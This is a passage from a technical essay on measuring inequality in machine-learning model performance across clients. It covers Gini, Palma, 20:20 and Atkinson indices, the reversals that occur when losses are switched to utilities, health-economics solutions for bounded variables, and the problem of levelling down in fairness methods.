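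The 20:20 ratio was less useful because Lazovich and colleagues could calculate it only for impressions. For every other type, the bottom fifth of authors received nothing, so the denominator was zero. If we treat those ratios as infinite instead of missing, the 20:20 ratio makes impressions the most equal type, unlike the other indices. Profile clicks, for example, have a lower Gini than impressions. Only the Lorenz curve for impressions is above zero at the 20th percentile, so the curve for profile clicks must be higher somewhere else, and the two must cross.

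Lazovich and colleagues also found that impressions were distributed more equally among authors when tweets came from accounts a reader already followed than when Twitter recommended them from elsewhere. The Gini, the Atkinson measure and the top 1% share were so highly correlated in these data that the researchers used only the Gini for the rest of the analysis.

### Relative and absolute indices of prediction errors

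Indices can also disagree for a reason unrelated to Lorenz curves. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models that predict people's preferences do so equally well for everyone. Such models help train chatbots, so if a model predicts some people's preferences badly, a chatbot trained with it may suit them badly.

One of the datasets used by Gowaikar and colleagues contains 19,990 comparisons of street scenes in Montréal by 22 people chosen for their diversity. The researchers measured how accurate five versions of the model were for each person. The 20:20 ratios ranged only from 1.37 to 1.40, with margins of error of 0.02 to 0.04, so we can't use them to determine which version is fairest.

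The other dataset, Jester, contains ratings of 100 jokes. Gowaikar and colleagues selected 1,000 people who had rated every joke and whose tastes differed widely. They trained a model to predict a joke's rating from its text, and measured each person's loss as mean squared error. To account for differences in how people use rating scales, they adjusted the ratings in three ways before training. Min-max scaling stretches each person's ratings to run from −1 to 1. Normalisation gives everyone the same mean and spread. Mehestan scaling adjusts each person's ratings using everyone's ratings. The values are averages over five training runs.

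| | Normalisation | Min-max | Mehestan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.886 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.102 |
| Generalised entropy, order 0 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.067 |
| 20:20 ratio | 4.81 | 4.84 | 2.81 |
| Standard deviation | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.337 |
| Largest error minus smallest | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.19 |

The printed Gini values look too low. With a 20:20 ratio of 4.81, the Gini can't be below about 0.15, and it is that low only when everyone outside the best-off fifth has the same error. The other indices suggest that the true values are about twice those printed. If so, correcting them wouldn't change the order of the methods.

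The Gini, the entropy index and the 20:20 ratio all rank Mehestan scaling as the most equal method by a wide margin, while the standard deviation and the gap between the largest and smallest errors rank it as the least equal. The rankings differ because the first three indices are relative, the last two are absolute, and the mean error is more than three times as high under Mehestan scaling as under normalisation or min-max scaling. Dividing the standard deviation and the gap by the mean makes Mehestan scaling the most equal on those measures too. The standard deviation is then 0.38 of the mean, against 0.52 for both other methods, and the gap is 2.5 times the mean, against 2.9 for normalisation and 3.0 for min-max scaling.

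Part of the higher error may come from the scale of the ratings. Min-max scaling and normalisation both keep ratings between −1 and 1, but the description of Mehestan scaling mentions no such limit. If Mehestan scaling spread the ratings over a range 1.8 times as wide, the squared errors would rise by a factor of about 3.3 even if the prediction errors stayed the same size relative to the range. Only the absolute indices would change.

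## Measuring losses or measuring utilities

Most inequality indices can rank two models differently on accuracy than on error rate, even though the two measures contain the same information. Models A and B illustrate this if each client's utility is defined as 3 minus its loss. The cap of 3 is arbitrary, but it is above the largest loss, so every utility is positive. Model A then has nine utilities of 2.2 and one of 0.2, Model B has two of 2.8 and eight of 1.8, and both have a mean of 2.

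| Index | Losses (A, B) | More equal | Utilities (A, B) | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.18, 0.16 | B | 0.09, 0.08 | B |
| 20:20 ratio | 2.25, 6 | A | 1.83, 1.56 | B |
| Palma ratio | 0.875, 0.43 | B | 0.32, 0.39 | A |
| Atkinson measure, ε = 1 | 0.093, 0.161 | A | 0.135, 0.017 | B |

Only the Gini coefficient ranks Models A and B the same way on losses and on utilities. The Palma ratio's ranking reverses because its top tenth is the worst-off client when we measure losses but the best-off client when we measure utilities. The best-off client has a utility of 2.2 under Model A and 2.8 under Model B.

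Measuring utilities instead of losses swaps the two groups in the 20:20 ratio. The denominator becomes the total utility of the worst-off fifth, which is 2.4 under Model A and 3.6 under Model B.

The Atkinson measure is most sensitive to the smallest value. After losses are converted to utilities, that value belongs to the client on which Model A fails, so the measure works as Atkinson intended.

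### When the Gini keeps its order

The proof for the Gini is short. Suppose that every utility is c − x, where x is the client's loss and c is the cap. The difference between two clients is the same size either way, because |(c − xᵢ) − (c − xⱼ)| = |xᵢ − xⱼ|. Only the mean in the denominator changes, from μ to c − μ, so

G(utilities) = G(losses) × μ / (c − μ).

If two models have the same mean loss, the positive factor μ / (c − μ) is the same for both, so multiplying by it doesn't change which value is larger. For Models A and B the factor is 1/2, so 0.18 and 0.16 become 0.09 and 0.08.

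Switching from losses to utilities can reverse how an index ranks two models, even when their means are equal. If we subtract each loss from 2 to get utilities, the model with nine losses of 0.9 and one of 1.9 swaps lists with its mirror image, which has nine losses of 1.1 and one of 0.1. So an index that rates the first model as more unequal on losses must rate it as less unequal on utilities. Only indices that give both lists the same value, as the Gini does, avoid this reversal. We can use the power mean of order 3 to pick out the model that fails one client, but it would pick out the other model if we applied it to utilities by mistake.

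When two models have different mean losses, the Gini coefficient can rank them differently on losses than on utilities. Suppose a model has error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 for its two clients, and a weaker model has error rates of 0.4 and 0.7. The weaker model is more equal when the Gini is computed on error rates (0.14 against 0.25), but less equal when it is computed on accuracies (0.17 against 0.06).

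| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.7 |
| Gini of error rates | 0.25 | 0.136 |
| Accuracies | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| Gini of accuracies | 0.063 | 0.167 |

The stronger model is nearly twice as unequal as the weaker one on error rates, but less than half as unequal on accuracies. With only two clients, Lorenz curves cannot cross, so every relative index that satisfies anonymity and the strong principle of transfers gives the same two conflicting rankings.

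### Attainments and shortfalls

Health economists ran into this problem about twenty years ago. Many of their variables have an upper limit, so they can measure either the attainment, such as the share of children who are vaccinated, or the shortfall, such as the share who are not. Attainments correspond to utilities, and shortfalls to losses.

Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues (2002), in *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality*, compared Sweden and Australia on the eight scales of the SF-36 health questionnaire. They used the concentration index, a relative of the Gini that ranks people by income instead of by health. When they turned the health scores into measures of morbidity, the ranking of the two countries reversed on two of the eight scales, and the ranking of the scales within each country also changed. No country ranking reversed when they used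 the generalised concentration index, which depends on absolute differences.

*When the technical is also normative* (Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei, 2022) illustrates the effect with five people whose life expectancy rises with their income. If the longest possible life is 120 years, the concentration index is 0.095 for years lived and −0.152 for years lost. The index for years lost is negative because the poorest people lose the most years. It is also larger in magnitude because people lose fewer years on average than they live, so the same differences are larger relative to the mean.

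The choice between measuring losses and measuring utilities involves a moral disagreement. *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis* argues that relative indices of attainments and of shortfalls embody fundamentally different judgements about equity. Suppose retraining halves two clients' error rates, from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.2. A relative index of errors stays the same because both rates fell by the same proportion. But the accuracies rise from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.8, and their Gini falls from 0.071 to 0.029. Suppose instead that retraining multiplies accuracies of 0.3 and 0.6 by 1.5. Their relative inequality doesn't change, but the error rates go from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.1, which is much more unequal.

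A developer who picks a relative index is therefore also deciding whether an even-handed improvement takes the same percentage off everyone's errors or adds the same percentage to everyone's accuracy. Neither is obviously right, but the first seems more natural when errors are rare. If each error is a missed tumour, few people would say that accuracies of 99.9% and 99% are practically equal.

### One index for both sides

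Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, called the classical measures one-sided and derived two indicators that work for both attainments and shortfalls, one from the Gini family and one from the coefficient of variation family. He required perfect complementarity, meaning that an index must have the same value for attainments and for shortfalls.

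The absolute Gini, which is the ordinary Gini multiplied by the mean, has this property. It is half the average gap between clients, and the gaps stay the same size when we subtract each loss from a cap. Whether we measure losses or utilities, it is 0.18 for Model A and 0.16 for Model B, and in the two-client example it is 0.05 for the stronger model and 0.075 for the weaker one.

Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, studied a seemingly less demanding requirement. An index must rank any two populations the same way on attainments as on shortfalls, but its values for the two may differ. They proved that no relative index can do this, and neither can the indices that economists have proposed as intermediate between relative and absolute. The two-client example is enough to rule out relative indices that satisfy the strong principle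 of transfers.

An absolute index can still rank models differently on losses and on utilities. One such index is the mean minus the smallest value. On losses, it measures how far the best-off client is ahead of the mean, which is 0.2 for Model A and 0.8 for Model B. On utilities, it measures how far the worst-off client is behind the mean, which is 1.8 for Model A and 0.2 for Model B, so the ranking reverses.

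Lambert and Zheng worked out exactly which absolute indices pass, in two broad classes:

- An index that averages some function of each client's distance from the mean passes if the function treats equal distances above and below the mean alike. Squaring does, so the variance passes.
- An index that weights clients by rank passes if the weights at mirrored ranks, such as first and last, are equal and opposite. The absolute Gini passes.

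If an index must also split into inequality within and between subgroups, the variance is the only survivor.

Consistency has a serious drawback for anyone who cares about badly served clients. As Lambert and Zheng explained in a 2010 lecture with the same title, an index in the first class that passes cannot satisfy the principle of diminishing transfers, which gives transfers more weight at the low end of the list. They reasoned that reducing differences makes sense for both goods and bads, but extra concern for low values makes sense only for goods such as attainment, since a low shortfall means a client is doing well. For example, such an index gives the same value to the mirror-image models, although one fails one client and the other favours one.

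An absolute index also depends on the units of the loss.

Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025) proved in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* that Lambert and Zheng's condition is equivalent to Erreygers's. This is because a list x and its list of shortfalls, s, swap places when each is replaced by its shortfalls. So if the index is no higher for x than for s, consistency implies that it is also no higher for s than for x, and the two values must be equal.

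### Two indices instead of one

Bosmans (2016) rejected the assumption, shared by Erreygers and by Lambert and Zheng, that the same index must measure inequality in both attainments and shortfalls. It is reasonable to require that inequality comparisons agree whether they use attainments or shortfalls, but using the same index for both is a separate condition. The restrictions disappear without it.

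*Inequality measurement for bounded variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2022), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, gives a pair of measures based on the ordinary Gini. The measure for accuracies is their Gini, and the measure for error rates is their Gini multiplied by the mean error and divided by the mean accuracy. The two measures are always equal, so using accuracies or error rates gives the same result. For the stronger model, both equal 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.063.

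This suits model losses well, because it lets an index give more weight to badly served clients. On losses, for example, we can average the squared amounts by which clients' losses exceed the mean, ignoring everyone below it. The corresponding index on utilities averages the squared amounts by which clients' utilities fall short of the mean. Both indices give 0.324 for Model A and 0.032 for Model B, and both rank the mirror-image models in the right order.

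We could equally start with the Gini of error rates and construct a partner for accuracies. That pair would also be free of contradictions, but the stronger model would be more unequal under it, whereas it is more equal under the first pair. Bosmans's solution removes the inconsistency but still leaves us to choose between the pairs on moral grounds, as it probably should.

Another proposal, from Lasso de la Vega and Aristondo's *Proposing indicators to measure achievement and shortfall inequality consistently*, is to calculate an index on both attainments and shortfalls and combine the two values in a mean that weights them equally. This works with relative indices, but the ranking can depend on the kind of mean. The arithmetic mean of the two Ginis is 0.156 for the stronger model and 0.152 for the weaker, while the harmonic mean is 0.10 and 0.15, which reverses the ranking.

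The harmonic mean agrees with the absolute Gini because it is the absolute Gini rescaled by the cap, c. If D is the absolute Gini, the ordinary Gini is D / μ on losses and D / (c − μ) on utilities. The average of their reciprocals is c / (2D), so the harmonic mean is 2D / c.

### Inequality as a share of the maximum

Permanyer and colleagues start from a different problem with bounded variables. If the mean accuracy is 0.9, the Gini of the accuracies cannot exceed 0.1, which occurs when nine-tenths of the clients have an accuracy of 1 and the rest have 0. The Gini of the corresponding error rates can be as high as 0.9. A model with high average accuracy will therefore have a low Gini for accuracies, however its errors are distributed among clients.

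Researchers often overlook this. Contoyannis and colleagues reviewed studies of health inequality and found that 40 of 42 used measures with limits at both ends. Only 20 of those 40 acknowledged that the possible range of their index might vary, and two related their results to that range.

Permanyer and colleagues divide the observed inequality by the largest value possible with the same mean. They justify this with what they call the maximality principle, which says that all distributions with some clients at the upper limit and all the others at the lower one should count as equally unequal, whatever their means. The reason is that no transfer can make such a distribution more unequal. For the Gini in a large population with mean μ and values between 0 and c, the maximum is 1 − μ/c, so the normalised version is G / (1 − μ/c). This gives the same result for error rates and accuracies. For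 the stronger model, it is 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.31 on error rates and 0.0625 / 0.2 = 0.31 on accuracies.

All of these solutions are consistent in at least the sense that their authors intended, but they don't agree about the two-client example.

| Measure | Stronger model | Weaker model | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Gini | 0.05 | 0.075 | stronger |
| Gini of accuracies, with its partner for errors | 0.063 | 0.167 | stronger |
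| Gini of errors, with its partner for accuracies | 0.25 | 0.136 | weaker |
| Ordinary mean of the two Ginis | 0.156 | 0.152 | weaker |
| Harmonic mean of the two Ginis | 0.10 | 0.15 | stronger |
| Normalised Gini | 0.31 | 0.30 | weaker |

The choice can matter for real data too. Permanyer and colleagues tracked hepatitis B vaccination across countries from 1990 to 2012, as the average rate rose from near zero to about 90%. Relative inequality, measured by the coefficient of variation, fell throughout. Absolute inequality, measured by the standard deviation, rose until the average was about halfway and then fell. The normalised standard deviation was stable at first and fell later. In the 2022 version of the paper, which covers child survival and completed education, the normalised Gini rose in periods when the average was close to its limit and both the relative and absolute Gini were falling.

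The main drawback of normalising appears near the limits. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 100% for one client and 98% for another. No two accuracies with the same average could be further apart, so the version of the index for a fixed number of clients gives this model the maximum score of 1, the same as a model with accuracies of 100% and 0%. The version that allows populations of different sizes gives the first model about 0.5, which still seems high for a gap of two percentage points. The method also needs an upper limit, which many losses don't have.

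### Losses without an upper limit

Logarithmic losses and squared errors can be arbitrarily large. Cousins argues that machine learning has no clearly neutral way to convert losses into utilities, and that for losses with no upper limit it is in general impossible to define a matching non-negative gain without changing which model is best. A developer who still wants utilities has to pick a conversion, and three are common or natural.

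One way to turn losses into utilities is to subtract each loss from a chosen cap. The cap must be at least as large as the largest loss, or some utilities will be negative. The loss from blind guessing can be too small a cap, although it would make utility measure the improvement over guessing. With ten possible answers that loss is 2.30, and the worst-off client in Model A would have a utility of −0.50. For linear regression, Heidari and colleagues similarly add a constant, defining a person's benefit as the prediction minus the true value plus 1. Every benefit is positive only if no prediction is too low by 1 or more. Speicher and colleagues adapt the benefit function to the kind of fairness they want to measure.

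For Models A and B the exact cap doesn't matter, because any cap from 2.8 upwards gives the same four verdicts as 3. It can matter when the means differ. Suppose one model has losses of 1 and 2, and a second has losses of 0.2 and 1.4. With a cap of 3, the Gini of the utilities is 0.167 for the first model and 0.136 for the second. With a cap of 10, the values are 0.029 and 0.033. The verdict changes at a cap of 5, and we couldn't determine from the clients whether the cap should be above or below 5.

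Defining utility as the reciprocal of the loss requires no cap, and halving the loss doubles the utility. But the reciprocal is undefined at a loss of zero and extremely sensitive to small changes near zero. Cutting a loss from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the utility from 5 to 10, while cutting one from 2.8 to 2.7 raises it from 0.36 to 0.37.

**The exponential of minus the loss** lies between 0 and 1 for a non-negative loss. It has a clear meaning for logarithmic losses because it undoes the logarithm. For a single example, it is the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and for a client's average loss, it is the geometric mean of those probabilities. Model A's clients get 45% or 6%, and Model B's get 82% or 30%.

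The order of averaging and converting matters. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the right answers for a client's two examples, the average loss is 1.20, which converts to 0.3. Converting each loss first and then averaging gives 0.5.

| Index (A, B) | Losses | 3 − loss | Reciprocal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.40 | 0.09, 0.20 |
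| 20:20 ratio | 2.25, 6 | 1.83, 1.56 | 1.56, 6 | 1.76, 2.72 |
| Palma ratio | 0.875, 0.43 | 0.32, 0.39 | 0.30, 1.5 | 0.32, 0.68 |
| Atkinson measure, ε = 1 | 0.093, 0.161 | 0.135, 0.017 | 0.050, 0.285 | 0.104, 0.091 |

Every index in the table favours Model A in at least one column and Model B in another. Even the Gini's ranking reverses, although the mean losses are equal, because the proof covers only conversions that preserve the gaps between losses. The gap between the two kinds of client is 2.0 in losses for Model A and 1.0 for Model B. The gaps become 0.39 and 0.52 after the exponential conversion, and 0.89 and 4.17 after the reciprocal. Both conversions give a difference between high losses less weight than an equal difference between low ones, so they play down Model A's failure relative to Model B's favouritism.

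As long as a higher loss always means a lower utility, converting losses to utilities doesn't change who is worst off, so Model B's worst-off client does better than Model A's in every column. Cousins therefore names the worst-off value as one of two summaries for which it makes no difference whether we minimise losses or maximise utilities. The other is the ordinary mean, but only if the conversion is by subtraction.

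Nakakita and colleagues define the 20:20, Palma and Atkinson measures for utilities in an appendix, and propose applying them to losses by taking reciprocals. Taking reciprocals preserves the ratio of the largest value to the smallest, because the largest loss becomes the smallest reciprocal and the smallest loss becomes the largest. It doesn't exactly preserve ratios between group means, because the mean of several reciprocals isn't the reciprocal of the original values' mean. For example, Model A's 20:20 ratio is 2.25 on losses but 1.56 on reciprocals.

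The appendix may also explain the apparently reversed fractions in the Palma example. The Palma ratio of utilities compares the best-off tenth with the worst-off 40%. Its nearest equivalent for losses is the mean loss of the worst-off 40% divided by that of the best-off tenth, so α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, as in the example. The example is therefore roughly right for the Palma ratio of utilities, while the main description is right for the Palma ratio of losses. The two measures rank Models A and B in opposite orders.

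### Scaffold and DRFA on small photographs

In Nakakita and colleagues' results on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the training method Scaffold scores better than DRFA on both of their inequality indices.

| | Scaffold | DRFA |
|---|---|---|
| 20:20 ratio of losses | 1.61 | 2.28 |
| Gini of losses | 0.101 | 0.167 |
| Mean accuracy | 13.7% | 34.0% |
| Accuracy of the worst-off fifth | 0.0% | 6.2% |
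| Accuracy of the best-off fifth | 34.5% | 57.6% |

Under Scaffold, a fifth of the clients get essentially no photographs right. Under DRFA, the worst-off fifth do better but still badly, and the best-off fifth are about nine times as accurate as they are.

By the Gini coefficient, too, Scaffold is less unequal than DRFA on losses but more unequal on accuracies. Nakakita and colleagues report the coefficient only for losses, but their group averages determine the ranking on accuracies if all clients count equally. If every client in the worst-off fifth, the middle 60% and the best-off fifth had its group's mean accuracy, Scaffold's Gini would be 0.40, and any variation within the groups could only raise it. DRFA's Gini can be at most 0.38 given its group averages.

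This is more than a change of direction, because accuracy is not a function of the loss. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability, while the loss depends on the probability of the right answer. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 13% for every photograph and divides the rest equally among the other nine kinds of object. A client with only cat photographs has an accuracy of 100% and a loss of 2.04. A client with no cats has an accuracy of 0% and a loss of 2.34. The losses are nearly equal because the model has learned almost nothing, but the accuracies are as unequal as they can be. Something like this may have happened with Scaffold, whose mean accuracy is not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

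The loss indices are of some use on this task. The three methods with the lowest 20:20 ratios, all below 1.2, also have by far the best accuracy for the worst-off fifth, at about 25%. But DRFA ranks last of the six methods on the indices, behind both FedAvg and Scaffold, although FedAvg's worst-off fifth has an accuracy of 0.06%. I would trust the accuracies here, since an evenly spread loss is of little use to a client who needs the photographs labelled correctly.

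### Overlap scores and distance errors

The Fairboard study by Ruffle and colleagues combines measures where higher is better and measures where lower is better in one ranking. For each of 18 brain-tumour models, they calculated seven inequality indices on 28 performance measures, seven measures for each of four tumour regions. Higher is better for four of the seven measures: the Dice overlap, sensitivity, precision, and the share of the predicted surface within 1 mm of the true one. Lower is better for two others, which are distances between the predicted and true boundaries. The last is volume similarity, which they describe as the ratio of predicted to true volume. Taken literally, its best value would be 1, and both higher and lower values would be worse.

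Ruffle and colleagues know that the direction matters, since they warn in the caption to their brain maps that the colours have the opposite meaning for one of the distances. For the inequality indices, the only adjustment they mention is shifting the smallest value to 0.000001 where an index cannot handle zeros. This does not reverse the direction of the values, and it could distort the index if they applied it to lists without zeros. Overlap scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 have a Gini of 0.026, but shifting them so that the lowest is almost zero raises it to 0.44.

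If Ruffle and colleagues did not reverse the distances, this affects some indices more than others. The Gini, the coefficient of variation, the generalised entropy of order 2 and the Hoover index (the share of the total that would have to move to make everyone equal) treat the two ends of a list alike, apart from dividing by the mean, so the direction matters only when models have different average results. The other three, the Atkinson measure, the Theil index and the Palma ratio, respond differently to the two ends. With ε = 0.5, the Atkinson measure is most sensitive to the patients with the worst outlines when applied to overlap scores, and to those with the best outlines when applied to unreversed distances.

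The average results do differ, and this affects one of Ruffle and colleagues' main findings, that more accurate models also tend to be more equitable. On scores with an upper limit, part of this association is nearly automatic, because a high average leaves little room for differences. Distances have no upper limit, and a model that halved every patient's boundary error would score the same on all seven indices. The finding would be more convincing if it held for the distances alone.

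One model came first for both performance and equity, and the same four models led under every weighting of the two. Only eight of the 28 measures are distances, so they seem unlikely to change the winner or the top four, though they could easily change the order further down.

Converting the distances to utilities would be a poor remedy, because distances have no natural cap and the choice of conversion could decide the ranking. It would be better to follow Bosmans and choose the index according to whether higher values are better or worse, using the Atkinson measure for overlap scores and a power mean of order above 2, divided by the ordinary mean, for distances. Both indices would respond most to the patients whose tumours the model outlines worst. Separate equity rankings for overlap scores and distances would also let readers see whether the two rankings agree.

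## Lower inequality with worse results, and training against an index

Suppose a developer retrains Model A and every client's loss rises by 1, to 1.8 for nine clients and 3.8 for the tenth. Every client is worse off, but the Gini coefficient falls from 0.18 to 0.09, well below Model B's 0.16, because the gaps between clients are unchanged while the mean has doubled.

The other relative indices are misleading in the same way. The 20:20 ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.56, the Palma ratio from 0.875 to 0.53, and the Atkinson measure at ε = 1 from 0.093 to 0.030. Absolute indices stay the same in this case, but they can also improve when a model gets worse. If retraining raised the nine losses of 0.8 to 2.8 and left the tenth client's loss unchanged, all ten losses would be 2.8, and every inequality index would indicate perfect equality.

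Making a distribution more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off is called levelling down.

### The levelling-down objection

The best-known argument about levelling down comes from a lecture by the philosopher Derek Parfit, *Equality or Priority?* (1991). Its target is the view that inequality is bad in itself, and not only because of its effects. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

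1. If inequality is bad in itself, an outcome with less inequality is better in at least one respect.
2. Levelling down reduces inequality.
3. An outcome cannot be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.
4. Levelling down is better for nobody.

Levelling down, by definition, reduces inequality and helps nobody. It must therefore improve the outcome in one respect if inequality is bad in itself, but in no respect if only benefits to someone can improve an outcome. The dispute is about these two premises. Parfit concluded that inequality is not bad in itself and preferred what he called the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. For losses, this means cutting a loss of 2.8 by 0.1 matters more than cutting a loss of 0.8 by 0.1, but both are improvements, and raising any loss always counts against a model.

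Many egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. They can say that adding 1 to every loss of Model A makes it more equal but far worse at serving people, so it is worse overall. Parfit (2012) thought this reply was not enough, because we should also reject a theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are sensible. *Equality, priority or what?* (Temkin, 2003) defends egalitarianism and argues that giving priority to the worse off is no substitute for it.

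A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that the levelled-down model is worse overall. Only a strict egalitarian, who cares about nothing but equality, would choose it. But a developer who selects models by an inequality index alone is judging them as a strict egalitarian would, probably without meaning to.

### How fairness methods level down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that this happens regularly when developers try to make classifiers fair to different groups. Its main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Recall is the share of future cancer patients whom the system flags as high risk. The developer can raise recall for Black patients by changing the least certain "low risk" predictions to "high risk", but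 this also causes more false alarms.

At some point, further false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap in recall may remain. The developer can still close it by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk", but then more of their cancers go unnoticed and no Black patient is better off.

Developers usually look for the most accurate classifier that has equal recall for both groups. That recall tends to fall between the groups' original levels, because both groups have uncertain predictions, and changing these reduces accuracy only slightly. Raising the worse-served group to the other group's level would mean changing predictions that are more likely to be right, which reduces accuracy more.

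To see how common the pattern is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In Fairlearn they enforced three fairness measures in turn, and each time the gap closed partly because the better-served group did worse. The other group did better, so these results are not pure levelling down. The usual reports give only the gap between the groups, not each group's result, so readers can't tell whether the better-served group had to lose anything for the other to gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods lowered average recall for every group.

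They accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. When a county in Oregon faced a lawsuit over marriage licences for same-sex couples, it stopped issuing licences to anyone until the state's marriage law was settled, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Levelling down may also be necessary when a resource such as money for college sports is scarce. But recall is not scarce in this sense, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't stop another from being diagnosed correctly.

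Federated learning is a harder case because all clients share one model, so lowering one client's loss may require raising another's. An inequality index can't distinguish this trade-off from levelling down.

### Putting the mean and the spread in one number

The simplest remedy is to combine the index with the mean. For incomes, the economist Amartya Sen proposed multiplying the mean by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. A country with a mean income of 100 and a Gini of 0.3 scores 70, and it can raise its score by becoming richer or more equal.

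For losses the sign has to change. A lower score is now better, so multiplying by (1 − Gini) would reward inequality: Model A would score 0.82 and Model B 0.84, and Model A would win because its losses are more unequal. The right version is

mean loss × (1 + Gini).

This gives 1.18 for Model A, 1.16 for Model B, and 2 × 1.09 = 2.18 for Model A with 1 added to every loss. The levelled-down model is now clearly the worst.

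The mean loss times (1 + Gini) is the average of the larger loss when two clients are drawn at random, allowing the same client to be drawn twice. This is because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, and half the average gap is the mean times the Gini. Sen's version for incomes is the average of the smaller of two incomes drawn the same way.

Levelling down can never improve the score, because raising a loss cannot lower the larger loss in any pair. The score is also a weighted sum of the losses, and every weight is positive. If we rank n clients from the smallest loss to the largest, the score is the sum of (2i − 1)xᵢ / n², where xᵢ is the loss at rank i. With ten clients, the best-off client gets 1% of the weight and the worst-off gets 19%.

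The combined score also avoids the contradictions between losses and utilities, as long as each utility is a fixed cap c minus the loss. The mean utility times (1 − Gini of the utilities) equals c minus the mean loss times (1 + Gini of the losses), so both versions rank any two models the same way. In the earlier two-client example, the stronger model, with error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, was more unequal than the weaker one on errors but more equal on accuracies. The stronger model has the better combined score on both measures, with 0.25 against 0.625 on errors, where lower is better, and 0.75 against 0.375 on accuracies, where higher is better.

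The drawback is that the formula fixes how much the spread counts relative to the mean. A developer who cares more about the worst-off clients could choose steeper weights. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) uses this wider family, which allows any weights that give worse-off people at least as much weight as better-off ones. The q-fair objective from federated learning also combines the mean and the spread, but its weights depend on the losses themselves.

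### Generalised Lorenz curves

Some comparisons don't depend on the exchange rate. An ordinary Lorenz curve plots shares of the total, so it doesn't show how large the total is. The generalised Lorenz curve, which the economist Anthony Shorrocks introduced in 1983, doesn't divide by the total. For utilities, it plots the smallest utility, then the sum of the two smallest, and so on. If one curve is nowhere below another and somewhere above it, the first distribution is better by every welfare function that adds up the same increasing, strictly concave function of each person's utility.

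For losses we start with the worst-off client and add up the largest losses, and lower sums are better.

| Sum of the largest losses | Model A | Model B | Model A with 1 added to each loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 client | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 clients | 3.6 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 clients | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| 8 clients | 8.4 | 9.6 | 16.4 |
| 10 clients | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The last column is higher than the other two in every row, so the levelled-down model is worse than both Model A and Model B, however much a developer dislikes inequality. The curves for Models A and B still cross, as their ordinary Lorenz curves did, so choosing between them still requires judgement.

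Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) use these curves to define fairness in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*. They study recommender systems, which have to be fair to users, who want good recommendations, and to the producers of the recommended items, who want to be seen. They call a set of rankings fair if no other feasible set would improve one side's generalised Lorenz curve without worsening the other's. This rules out levelling down, because undoing it would raise the curve.

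They also explain that a plain inequality index is safe when the total being shared is fixed. Total exposure is fixed because every position on the screen goes to some item, so less inequality in exposure always means that some items gained. Users' total utility is not fixed, so, as they put it, "we can decrease inequalities while dragging everyone's utility to 0".

Do and colleagues proved that this can happen under realistic conditions in a system that recommends users to each other, such as a dating app. Suppose the system maximises total utility minus β times the standard deviation of users' utilities. For any number of users from five upwards, they construct a case in which some value of β leaves every user worse off than their own method does. As β grows, total utility goes to zero.

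Their own method maximises a welfare function of the same form as Atkinson's, with α = 1 − ε. They tested it on an artificial task made from Twitter data, recommending possible mutual followers to about 13,000 users. Lowering α from 1 to −5 raised the total utility of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but reduced the total for all users from about 17,000 to 6,400. Both results count as fair by their definition. The curves can rule out pointless sacrifices, but they can't show whether the gain for the worst-off justifies such a large loss in total utility.

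The comparison with the standard-deviation penalty is more useful. Close to strict equality, the penalty could no longer help the worst-off users and only reduced the utility of the others. When both methods gave the worst-off tenth the same utility, the method of Do and colleagues produced more inequality because it gave the other users more utility than the penalty did.

### Minimising the largest loss

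Another remedy is to ignore the spread and minimise the largest loss. By this rule Model B (1.2) beats Model A (2.8), which beats Model A with 1 added to each loss (3.8). Under certain conditions the rule also picks the option with the best generalised Lorenz curve. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) shows that if one way of ranking people has a better curve than all the alternatives, it is also the one that gives priority to the worst-off. Such a ranking exists when the only constraints are upper limits on how many members of a group may appear near the top.

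Minimising the largest loss doesn't reward levelling down, but it doesn't always penalise it. If the losses of Model A's nine better-off clients rise from 0.8 to 2.8, the largest loss is still 2.8. A tie-breaking rule called leximin solves this by comparing the second-largest losses when the largest are equal, then the third-largest, and so on. Do and colleagues show that their welfare function approaches this rule as α goes to minus infinity.

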